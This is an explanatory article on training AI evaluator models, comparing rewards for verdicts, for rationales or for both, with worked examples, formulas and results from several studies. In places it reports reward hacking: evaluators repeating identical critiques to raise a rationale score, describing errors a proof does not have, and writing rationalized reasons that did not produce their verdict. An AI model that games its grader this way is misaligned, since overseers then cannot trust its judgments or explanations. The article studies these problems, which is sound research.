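# When better explanations come with worse verdicts in trained AI evaluators

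## What is a trained evaluator, and how are its verdicts and its reasoning scored?

A trained evaluator is an AI model that developers have trained to judge the outputs of other models. Many evaluators are language models that write out their reasons, called the rationale, before they give a verdict, such as which of two answers is better. Either the rationale or the verdict can be good while the other is bad. Developers can train an evaluator by rewarding the verdict, the rationale or both.

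*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from advertising. A user asked for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, on the theme of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offered four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offered three labelled options under a heading that specified fewer than 100 characters. Human experts preferred B. They criticized A for never naming the product, for using hashtags, which do not suit an ad, and for running over 100 characters. Their only criticism of B was that it leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

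Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, judged the same pair and both chose B, so scoring only their verdicts would rate them equal. The smaller model, o3-mini, explained that B's heading mentions the character limit, its emoji look modern and its options are clearly labeled. It did not check the length of either answer or identify the missing product name, and it matched none of the four human points. The larger model, o3, checked the lengths, identified that A never mentions Tips and noted that B had dropped the "in advance" wording, matching three of the four points. Both are general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, but the same scoring applies to models trained for the job.

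### Kinds of evaluator

Researchers mainly use evaluators to train other models. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three sources of scores for language models: human feedback, answers that a program can check against a known solution, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies one by one. With human feedback, an evaluator called a reward model usually scores outputs in people's place, because they cannot rate every one.

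Evaluators also pick the best of several answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) gave an evaluator 32 answers to each question and ran a knockout tournament. Each match was one verdict on two answers, so finding a winner took 31 verdicts.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by what they produce. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so there is no rationale to grade. It is typically a language model whose word-producing layer has been replaced with one that produces a single value. A generative reward model writes a critique, and a program extracts the score or choice from that text. A semi-scalar model produces a critique and a separate number. Some evaluators score each answer on its own (from 1 to 10 in Liu and colleagues' system), while others choose the better of two.

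A critic is an evaluator whose text goes back to the model that wrote the answer. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one model answers a question, the critic says whether the answer is right and what to change, and the first model revises its answer. A proof verifier judges mathematical arguments, which may have no final number to check. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the errors it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

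### Scoring the verdict

Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match trusted labels, which may be human preferences, an answer key or experts' marks. Accuracy alone can be misleading. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. A rater who accepts every answer without reading it is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

For this reason many researchers report two rates: the share of good work the evaluator accepts and the share of bad work it rejects. *VerifierBench* (2026) adds the two percentages and subtracts 100, so an evaluator that accepts everything scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0 and a perfect one scores 100. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a similar pair of requirements completeness and soundness. Its soundness requirement is that the verifier reject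 wrong solutions even from a model that is trying to fool it.

Evaluators with similar combined scores can err in opposite directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, though on different test data. By the *VerifierBench* sum, they score about 50 and 59. A policy trained on the first verifier would often be rewarded for wrong answers, while one trained on AceMath-7B-RM would often go unrewarded for right ones.

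When an evaluator compares two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, a common fault is that the order of the answers affects its verdict. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents some pairs in both orders and counts the verdict on such a pair as correct only if it is right both times.

### Three ways to score a rationale

The zero for o3-mini comes from a measure of overlap with human reasons. Wang and colleagues took expert-annotated comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 break the experts' feedback into separate, concrete points. The resulting test has 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each. Another language model pairs the evaluator's reasons with the human points and scores each pair from 0 to 1. Each reason can be paired only once, so that one broad remark can't get credit for several specific points. The final score is the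 share of human points that the evaluator recovers, averaged over all comparisons. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a looser version, which measures how similar the evaluator's critique is to a human one. The researchers report that this signal is 85.71% accurate and attribute unstable training partly to its errors.

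Both versions treat the human reasons as the standard. Sun and colleagues object that a valid rationale may differ from the reference, and that one with unsupported claims may resemble it. A score of 0.4 could therefore mean that the evaluator's reasons were poor, or that they were good but no annotator wrote them down. Counting recovered points also does little to discourage made-up claims, because the only penalty for a false claim is that it takes up a place in the evaluator's list, which Wang and colleagues keep to a fixed length in testing.

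A meta-judge, meaning a model or person that grades the rationale, can look for invented claims directly. Shao and colleagues use a "meta-verifier" to check whether the errors a proof verifier reports are real and whether they justify its score. They added it because a verifier rewarded only for its scores could earn full reward on a flawed proof while describing nonexistent errors. The meta-judging scheme of Sun and colleagues also works without reference reasons. It splits the rationale into claims and grades whether the evidence supports them, whether they cover the issues that matter, and whether they are enough to establish the verdict. It then takes the cube root of the product of the three grades, so a high grade on one cannot fully make up for a low grade on another.

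Other meta-judges do compare the rationale with a reference. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to measure spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts that rest on wrong or irrelevant reasons. In the paper's example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the evaluator rightly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. Two of the models tested, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had nearly the same verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but their rates of spurious correctness were 59.0% and 40.0%.

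A meta-judge's grade, like any verdict, can be wrong. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and did the grading. When it took the test itself, it had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model, 5.6% on HelpSteer3 against 11.7% for the runner-up. Lai and colleagues validated the grader against human annotators, but some of that lead may come from Gemini-3-Pro grading its own reasons against references it also wrote.

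The remaining method scores a rationale by whether it helps someone revise the work. Xi and colleagues have the critic comment on an answer and another model revise it, then check the new answer against the known solution. This requires no reference reasons and no judgment of the prose. However, it can reward a critic whose verdict was wrong. If the critic calls a right answer wrong, but the other model ignores the comment and gives the right answer again, a reward based on the revised answer still goes to the critic. Xi and colleagues therefore measure separately how often revision fixes a wrong answer, how often it spoils a right one, and how often the critic judged the original answer correctly.

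### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a reader, or a weaker model, can follow and check a piece of reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is good. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades legibility from 0 to 4 and allows a high grade for confused reasoning if a person can follow it. Kirchner and colleagues set a stricter standard, that a reader should understand the text well enough to spot any errors. The rationale from o3-mini is legible by either standard, since a reader can easily follow it and quickly confirm that B has emoji, but emoji are a poor reason to choose an ad.

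Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. In the advertising case, o3-mini may really have chosen B for its emoji, which would make its rationale faithful but bad. But o3 may also have chosen B for some surface feature and found the respectable reasons afterwards, and its rationale would still have scored three out of four.

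Testing for faithfulness means changing what the evaluator sees. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the researchers changed labels attached to the material and examined the effect on the judges' explanations, which were often rationalizations. The experiments cover only summarization and report no confidence intervals, so they are stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

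### How a score changes the model

An evaluator can be trained with reinforcement learning. It reads a prompt and two answers, then writes a judgment, which a reward function scores. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of high-scoring judgments more probable and the text of low-scoring ones less probable.

A score of 0.6 means little until there is something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that Wang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both use, gets the comparison by sampling several outputs for the same input. For each output it computes

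advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

and raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage while lowering that of outputs with a negative one. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself. If every output in the group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that input.

*DeepSeekMath* also distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives one reward at the end for the result, from process supervision, which gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step. For an evaluator, outcome supervision means rewarding only the verdict, as in *Reward Reasoning Model*, where the right choice earns +1 and the wrong one −1. Process supervision means rewarding the rationale, either along with the verdict or instead of it. Wang and colleagues stress that rewarding a judge's reasons differs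 from rewarding a solver's steps toward an answer.

The choice of reward determines which judgments the model will imitate. Suppose an evaluator produces four judgments of the advertising pair, two with the right verdict and two with the wrong one. A wrong verdict can come with good reasons, since an evaluator may identify A's faults and still choose A. For this invented group, the table gives each judgment's advantage under three rewards.

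| Sampled judgment | Reward for verdict | Reward for rationale | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, 3 of 4 reasons | +1.00 | +0.96 | +1.73 |
| Right verdict, 0 of 4 reasons | +1.00 | −1.35 | −0.58 |
| Wrong verdict, 3 of 4 reasons | −1.00 | +0.96 | −0.58 |
| Wrong verdict, 1 of 4 reasons | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

When the reward depends only on the verdict, careful and careless reasoning that reach the same verdict are rewarded equally, so Sun and colleagues say this training leaves the rationale unconstrained. When the reward depends only on the rationale, training makes a wrong verdict more likely if good reasons accompany it. Wang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues multiply the two rewards, so a wholly wrong verdict gets no reward however good its reasons. However, a right verdict with worthless reasons gets no reward either. Sun and colleagues avoid this by adding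 the two scores with a smaller weight on the rationale, which ranks every right verdict above every wrong one. They use the ranking to choose training examples rather than as a reward in GRPO.

Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. With a trained evaluator, this can happen twice, first when a meta-judge's errors shape the evaluator and again when the evaluator's errors shape the policy.

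### The question

Two copies of the same model train on the same data under the same conditions, except that one is rewarded only for its verdict and the other for both its verdict and its rationale. Testing both on new cases shows whether adding the rationale reward raises the rationale score and lowers verdict accuracy. A more extreme variant rewards only the rationale.

A controlled comparison of this sort can show that a reward caused a loss. Comparing o3 with o3-mini cannot, because the two models differ in more than one way. That comparison shows only that verdict accuracy and rationale scores don't always rise together across models. A rise in the rationale score also needs a separate check, since the evaluator may have learned to write what its grader scores highly without finding better reasons.

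## Why might rewarding better explanations lower verdict accuracy?

Suppose the copy trained on both rewards ends up with higher-scoring rationales and less accurate verdicts. This could happen in at least four ways:

- Training moved the model's effort from checking the work to presenting its reasons.
- The rationale score rewarded something other than sound reasons, such as length, and the model learned to supply that.
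- The verdict depends so little on the written reasons that the reasons improved without it.
- A stricter or more helpful tone changed how readily the model accepts work.

Rewarding better explanations could also plausibly raise verdict accuracy. Good reasons contain information that a verdict label lacks, so rewarding them might teach the model what to check.

### Checking and presentation compete for effort

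The idea that a reward for one task can harm another comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, but opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking.

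In the economists' model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and extra effort on one makes effort on the others more burdensome. Higher pay for one task therefore draws effort from the rest, so a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure some of the work well. In their example, a customer can measure a home contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. If a careless job is worthless, a bonus for punctuality does harm by drawing effort away from the details.

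Tasks do not always compete, though. Suppose a school can measure only basic skills, but can measure them without error. The best rate of pay for teaching them is then

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is how much effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of teaching higher-order thinking rises as teachers do more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate falls, possibly below zero. If effort on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises above B₁.

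Learning to explain verdicts may or may not help an evaluator reach correct ones. Counting the characters in an ad helps it decide whether the ad meets a limit and also gives it something specific to write. But polishing the wording of a reason doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume only that a trained model behaves as if it were dividing a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. If λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the model's behavior, a quality with reward weight r and true importance w gets λr/w + (1 − λ) times its proper weight. A quality that the evaluation misses has r = 0, so it gets 1 − λ times its proper weight. With λ = 0.5, a quality rewarded at twice its importance would get 1.5 times its proper weight, and an unmeasured one would get half.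 They report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when the same effort improves several qualities at once.

Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, a trained model has limits. Developers cap the length of its responses, and an update that strengthens one habit may weaken another. But unlike the worker, it doesn't dislike effort or risk. The worker also does some work without incentive pay, because work is pleasant up to a point. Similarly, habits from earlier training lead a model to do some work that its current training doesn't reward.

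Two other differences weaken the analogy more. The worker already knows how to do each task, while training can teach a model to make checks it couldn't make before. The developers of an evaluator also usually have labels for its verdicts, so they can measure the important task, but rewarding only the rationale leaves those labels unused.

### A worked example

An invented model shows how large the effect could be. An evaluator gives a share a of its capacity to checking and the rest, b = 1 − a, to presentation. Let

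verdict accuracy = 0.6 + 0.3√a

rationale score = 0.2√a + 0.6√b

The square roots give both activities diminishing returns. The grader in this case gives presentation three times the weight of checking.

Rewarding either measure, or a weighted sum of the two, amounts to maximizing α√a + β√b for some α and β. At the best split, moving a little capacity in either direction gains nothing, so the two slopes are equal:

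α / (2√a) = β / (2√b)

This gives b/a = β²/α², and since a + b = 1,

a = α² / (α² + β²)

For the plain sum, α is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and β is 0.6, so a = 0.25/0.61, or about 0.41. The table gives the results for this and other rewards. In the last row, the grader detects substance, so the rationale score is 0.6√a + 0.1√b.

| Reward | Share spent on checking | Verdict accuracy | Rationale score |
|---|---|---|---|
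| Verdict only | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| Verdict + ¼ rationale | 0.84 | 0.876 | 0.420 |
| Verdict + rationale | 0.41 | 0.792 | 0.589 |
| Rationale only | 0.10 | 0.695 | 0.632 |
| Verdict + rationale, grader sees substance | 0.99 | 0.898 | 0.607 |

With the easily impressed grader, rewarding the plain sum of the verdict and rationale scores lowers accuracy by 11 points, and rewarding the rationale alone lowers it by about 20. Giving the rationale reward a quarter of the weight more than doubles the rationale score and lowers accuracy by only 2.4 points, because the first bit of effort moved from checking to presentation raises the score a lot and barely affects accuracy. With a grader that responds to substance, the loss of accuracy almost disappears.

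Multiplying the two rewards, as Wang and colleagues do, would not prevent the loss of accuracy here, because better presentation still raises the reward whenever the verdict is right. Accuracy would be about 0.78 if right verdicts were no more likely than wrong ones to have high-scoring reasons.

### The score stops tracking soundness

Developers want sound reasons but can reward only a score for them. Goodhart's law is often put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to a 1975 observation by Charles Goodhart and lists four mechanisms, all of which could affect rationales:

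- Regressional: the highest-scoring rationales owe part of their score to the grader's mistakes.
- Extremal: training produces rationales unlike any on which the developers tested the grader.
- Causal: sound rationales tend to include details, but adding details does not make a rationale sound.
- Adversarial: the model that writes the rationales exploits the grader's weaknesses.

How much harm follows depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the goal G plus an error. If G and the error are independent and follow the same bell curve, G rises on average by half as much as M, so selecting for high M still helps. But if huge errors are more common than huge values of G, the highest values of M come mostly from errors, and among them a higher M goes with a lower G. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025)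 calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization does harm rather than just becoming useless, as it does in the weak form.

A rationale grader would make a huge error if it gave a high score to a trick without merit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports such a case. Late in long training runs, the evaluator repeated identical critiques, and its rationale reward rose while its verdict reward fell. The researchers responded by telling the grader to check for repetition. They give no figures for the fall, but the pattern fits *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which found that optimizing an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often lowered performance on the true objective across a wide range of environments.

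An evaluator can learn to fool the grader that scores its rationales without its verdicts becoming less accurate. If training also rewards correct verdicts, it still favors them, and the rationale score may stop measuring the quality of the rationales. Accuracy falls if the evaluator relies on tricks instead of checking the work, or if the tricks earn more reward than correct verdicts do.

### Reasons and verdicts can move separately

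A rationale can improve while the verdict stays the same, because the rationale may be irrelevant or may not reflect how the evaluator reached its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared evaluators' critiques with human ones on pairs of answers. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter evaluator. Training can also widen the gap between verdicts and reasons. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding only verdicts made an evaluator's reasons agree less with human reasons.

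Correct verdicts sometimes came with flawed critiques, but wrong verdicts almost always did. This suggests that an evaluator with good reasons would seldom reach the wrong verdict. However, the critiques were compared with human critiques written to support the human verdicts, so a critique that argued for the other answer was unlikely to match. The figures also come from models that had not yet been rewarded for giving good reasons for wrong verdicts.

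A loose connection between explanations and verdicts can explain why better explanations might not improve accuracy, but not why accuracy would fall. Training can lower accuracy because a reward for the explanation also reinforces whatever verdict comes with it. A separate reward for the verdict counteracts this. When Xi and colleagues removed the terms that protected their critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, that ability dropped significantly.

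### A change of tone moves the threshold

An evaluator that accepts or rejects work has a threshold, which is how much evidence of a fault it needs before it rejects. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from the ability to tell good work from bad. Let H be the share of flawed work that the evaluator rejects and F the share of sound work that it wrongly rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

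sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower c means the evaluator rejects more readily.

A hypothetical evaluator that rejects 84% of flawed work and 16% of sound work has d′ = 2 and c = 0. If a stricter tone moves c to −1 without changing d′, the evaluator will reject 98% of flawed work and 50% of sound work. Its accuracy falls from 84% to 74% on an even mix of flawed and sound work. On a test where 90% of the work is flawed, its accuracy rises from 84% to 93%, even though it is no better at telling flawed work from sound work.

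Rewarding rationales could shift an evaluator's threshold toward rejection, because a critique that lists problems often looks more careful, and gives an author more to act on, than one that approves. A reward for sounding encouraging could shift the threshold toward approval. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a related effect, in which models that audit recommendations may reject more of them after reading a longer record of how each came about, without necessarily getting worse at spotting errors.

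Thresholds may also be easier to move than sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that instructions changed how readily models refused requests more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. That study concerns prompts and refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about training evaluators. The threshold matters less for an evaluator that picks the better of two answers, since it has to choose one.

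### Graded reasons may teach the evaluator what to check

The worked example leaves out learning. It assumes that the evaluator has a fixed capacity and already uses it as well as possible for whatever is rewarded, so rewarding verdicts alone gives the highest possible accuracy by construction. A real evaluator has to learn what to check, and verdict labels may not help it much with that.

One reason is that an evaluator can reach the right verdict by guessing. Suppose it finds the deciding fault in half of all pairs and picks at random in the rest. It is right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts are lucky guesses. Training on verdicts reinforces whatever reasons came with those guesses. With 100 possible answers instead of two, lucky guesses would make up only about 1% of the right answers. This is why *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that rewarding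 results works for mathematics problems but not for comparisons.

Verdict labels also carry little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that this kind of reinforcement learning absorbs roughly one bit per response, while learning to reproduce a text absorbs an amount that grows with the text's length. By that estimate, training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied about 320,000 bits. If an evaluator is right 90% of the time on a certain pair, all the judgments in a group of eight will be right 43% of the time, and the verdicts in that group will provide no training signal for GRPO. A rationale score could still separate the careful judgments in the group from the careless ones.

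Learning theory gives conditions under which explanations can replace examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, study a learner whose teacher explains the examples during training but is absent afterwards. For example, a program that classifies biopsy images might train on pathologists' reports as well as the images. The guaranteed error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/n when some available rule fits the problem perfectly. At the faster rate, a learner needs about 320 examples instead of 100,000. An ideal teacher, who revealed how far each example departs from the best rule, would give the faster rate even when no available rule fits perfectly. Real teachers cannot do this, so the gain depends on how good their explanations are.

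*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) analyzes a case closer to evaluator training, in which the learner sees both reasoning and answers but the test counts only answers. A faulty rule that gives the wrong answer to 1% of inputs takes about 100 examples to expose from answers alone, but only about two if its reasoning is also wrong on half of the inputs. In general, the number of examples needed falls from about d/ε to about d/I, where d is the complexity of the set of possible rules, ε is the tolerated error rate and I is the information from seeing the reasoning. I is the lowest value, among all rules with an error rate above ε, of −log of the probability that the rule matches the correct one in both reasoning and answer. If a faulty rule reasons exactly like the correct one until the last step, I is close to ε and the reasoning adds almost nothing.

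These learners see good explanations in full, whereas a reward reduces an evaluator's explanation to a number. A five-level score carries at most 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a right-or-wrong label. Scoring an evaluator's reasons should therefore teach it much less than showing it good ones. But counting bits is an imperfect guide to learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of training on one number per response puzzling because that number carries so little information.

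*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) questions whether rewards for individual steps are needed at all. It shows how a learner can estimate step rewards that add up to the totals it observes. If the learner's data cover the relevant steps well, it can do about as well as if it had seen the step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Those factors can be large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for a chain of 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps. Jia and colleagues' proof also assumes that the final reward is the sum of the step rewards. A verdict that is right by luck violates this assumption, because it earns full reward despite bad reasoning.

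### What each account predicts

If checking the case and presenting the rationale compete for room in the evaluator's reasoning, accuracy should fall as the developer gives the rationale more weight in the reward, especially on cases that need careful checking. Grading the rationale on substance or giving the evaluator more room to reason should reduce the loss. Goodhart's law predicts that accuracy and the rationale score should rise together at first, and that the score should later keep rising without accuracy. Scores from a grader with different weaknesses should not show those later gains.

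If an evaluator's rationales and verdicts are only loosely connected, the rationale score should rise while accuracy barely changes, as long as training also rewards verdicts. Without the verdict reward, accuracy should become unstable. If training has shifted the evaluator's threshold for accepting work, d′ (its ability to tell good work from bad) should stay about the same. The evaluator would catch more bad work and reject more good work, or do less of both, and adjusting the threshold should restore its accuracy.

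If the information argument is right, the copy with the rationale reward should be more accurate, particularly when labels are few or easy to guess. That advantage should vanish if the developer shuffles the same scores randomly among the rationales. Several of these effects could occur in one training run. An evaluator might gain accuracy early by learning what to check and lose it later by exploiting its grader, and a test at the end would miss both changes if they cancelled out.

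## What happens when reward models are trained on their verdicts, their reasons, or both?

At least four groups of researchers have trained one copy of an evaluator on its verdicts alone and another on both its verdicts and its reasons. The copy trained on both was usually more accurate, and its overall benchmark score was never more than 0.1 points below the other's. Accuracy fell in two other setups, one that rewarded reasons on only part of the training data and one that gave extra reward for a number the evaluator reported alongside its verdict. Training on reasons alone produced verdicts that contradicted the reasons.

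### Six ways to reward the same four judgments

Suppose an evaluator samples four judgments of the same pair of answers. Each judgment has a verdict score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and a rationale score between 0 and 1. The four (verdict, rationale) pairs are (1, 0.3), (0, 0.9), (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2). The table shows the reward each judgment would get under six rules. For this example, a rationale passes if it scores above 0.5, and the bonus and the rationale's weight in the sum are both 0.5.

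| Reward | (1, 0.3) | (0, 0.9) | (1, 0.8) | (0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rationale only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Verdict × rationale (Wang and colleagues) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 if the verdict is right and the rationale passes (Lai and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for a right verdict, plus a bonus if the rationale passes (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
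| Weighted sum (Sun and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

If the reward depends only on the rationale, the wrong verdict whose rationale scored 0.9 gets the highest reward. The group average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.30, so GRPO gives this judgment an advantage of +1.15, compared with +0.82 for the right verdict whose rationale scored 0.8. The right verdict with weak reasons gets −0.82, so training makes it less likely. The advantages of the two right verdicts cancel out, as do those of the two wrong ones, so training on this group does not favor right verdicts overall.

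Multiplying the two scores gives both wrong verdicts a reward of zero. The right verdict with good reasons gets an advantage of +1.61, but the one with weak reasons gets only +0.08, because its reward of 0.3 is barely above the group average of 0.275. If its rationale had scored 0.2, its reward would have been below average, and training would have discouraged a right verdict. The pass-or-fail rule is harsher, because it gives a right verdict with weak reasons the same reward as a wrong one. The bonus rule always gives right verdicts a higher reward than wrong ones.

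The weighted sum is (O + λQ)/(1 + λ), where O is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, Q is the rationale score and λ is the weight on the rationale. A right verdict gets at least 1/(1 + λ), even with a rationale score of 0, and a wrong one gets at most λ/(1 + λ). If λ is below 1, every right verdict therefore ranks above every wrong one. With λ = 2, a wrong verdict can rank higher. For example, a wrong verdict with a rationale score of 0.9 would get 0.60, while a right verdict with a rationale score of 0.3 would get 0.53.

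The guarantee doesn't help when every verdict in a group is wrong, because the best-reasoned mistake ranks highest. Sun and colleagues discard such groups. Under the product rule, every judgment in such a group scores zero, and the evaluator learns nothing from the group.

### Rewarding right verdicts for good reasons

Wang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the expert comparisons in HelpSteer3. The evaluator lists its reasons in order of importance, and another language model matches them one to one with the experts' points. The rationale score is the average precision of the list:

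rationale score = (sum of the precision at each matched place) ÷ (number of expert points)

The precision at a given place in the list is the share of reasons up to and including that place that match an expert's point. Suppose the experts made four points and the evaluator lists five reasons, of which three match. If the matches are in places 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. If the matches are in places 3, 4 and 5, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or 0.36.

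This measure rewards putting the important reasons first. However, it deducts nothing for bad reasons that come after the last match, and Wang and colleagues don't fix the length of the list during training. An evaluator can therefore add reasons at the end without lowering its score, and may gain a match. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that recall, which has a similar gap, tended to cause reward hacking. It used F1 instead, which also penalizes reasons that have no human counterpart.

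Lai and colleagues had no human reasons for most of their training data, so they used Gemini-3-Pro to write reference reasons. During training, an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, picks out the facts in the reference that decide the case, looks for them in the evaluator's rationale, and passes or fails the rationale. Sun and colleagues use no reference reasons. They sample eight judgments of each pair, score them, and train the evaluator to imitate the best and to prefer better judgments to worse ones.

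All four groups compared their method with verdict-only training on the same base model and data. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on each test. RM-Bench contains pairs of answers that differ subtly or in misleading ways, such as in style. JudgeBench uses hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Study | Model | Test | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
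| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| | | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| | | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| | | RewardBench2 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| | | PPE-Preference | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| | | RewardBench2 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| | | PPE-Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 |
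| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 7B model | Average of seven tests | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| | | JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| | | JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 48.3 | 52.0 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 15 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.1 points in another. The papers' tables give no margins of error for these comparisons, so the changes of less than a point may be due to chance. The gains of three to nine points are harder to attribute to chance, particularly because they appear in several model families and under different scoring methods.

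The averages hid few losses on particular kinds of question. Wang and colleagues' two models were each scored on four categories per benchmark, and only one of the 16 scores fell, from 95.9% to 95.5% in mathematics. With Sun and colleagues' method, Llama lost about two points each on JudgeBench's reasoning and mathematics questions but gained 8.5 on knowledge.

In Wang and colleagues' runs, both copies earned almost the same verdict reward throughout training. The copy with the rationale reward did not learn the training labels better, but it did better on new benchmarks. This fits the idea that graded reasons teach an evaluator what to check. However, the rationale reward also brought in the experts' points, which the other copy never saw, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rewarding reasons in general from the effect of that extra information.

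### Learning from judgments that are all right

Sun and colleagues also tested whether an evaluator can learn from reasons when every judgment in a group is right, so a verdict reward gives no signal. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. When all eight judgments of a pair were right, they matched the judgment with the best reasons against the one with the worst if the scores for those reasons differed by more than 0.25.

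One such pair concerns how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Answer A gives 6.62 hours, which is correct. Answer B gives about five minutes, because it divides by 3,600 where it should multiply. Both judgments favored A. The one that identified the conversion error scored 0.98. The other, which called the five-minute figure factually correct and preferred A mainly for its presentation, scored 0.49.

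Adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised Llama's accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench, counting a verdict as right only if it was right in both orders. Both judgments in each added pair had the right verdict, so the gain could not have come from teaching the evaluator which answer was better. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training data, since these pairs made up about 3,000 of the full method's 8,000 pairs.

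### Rewarding reasons when the verdict is wrong

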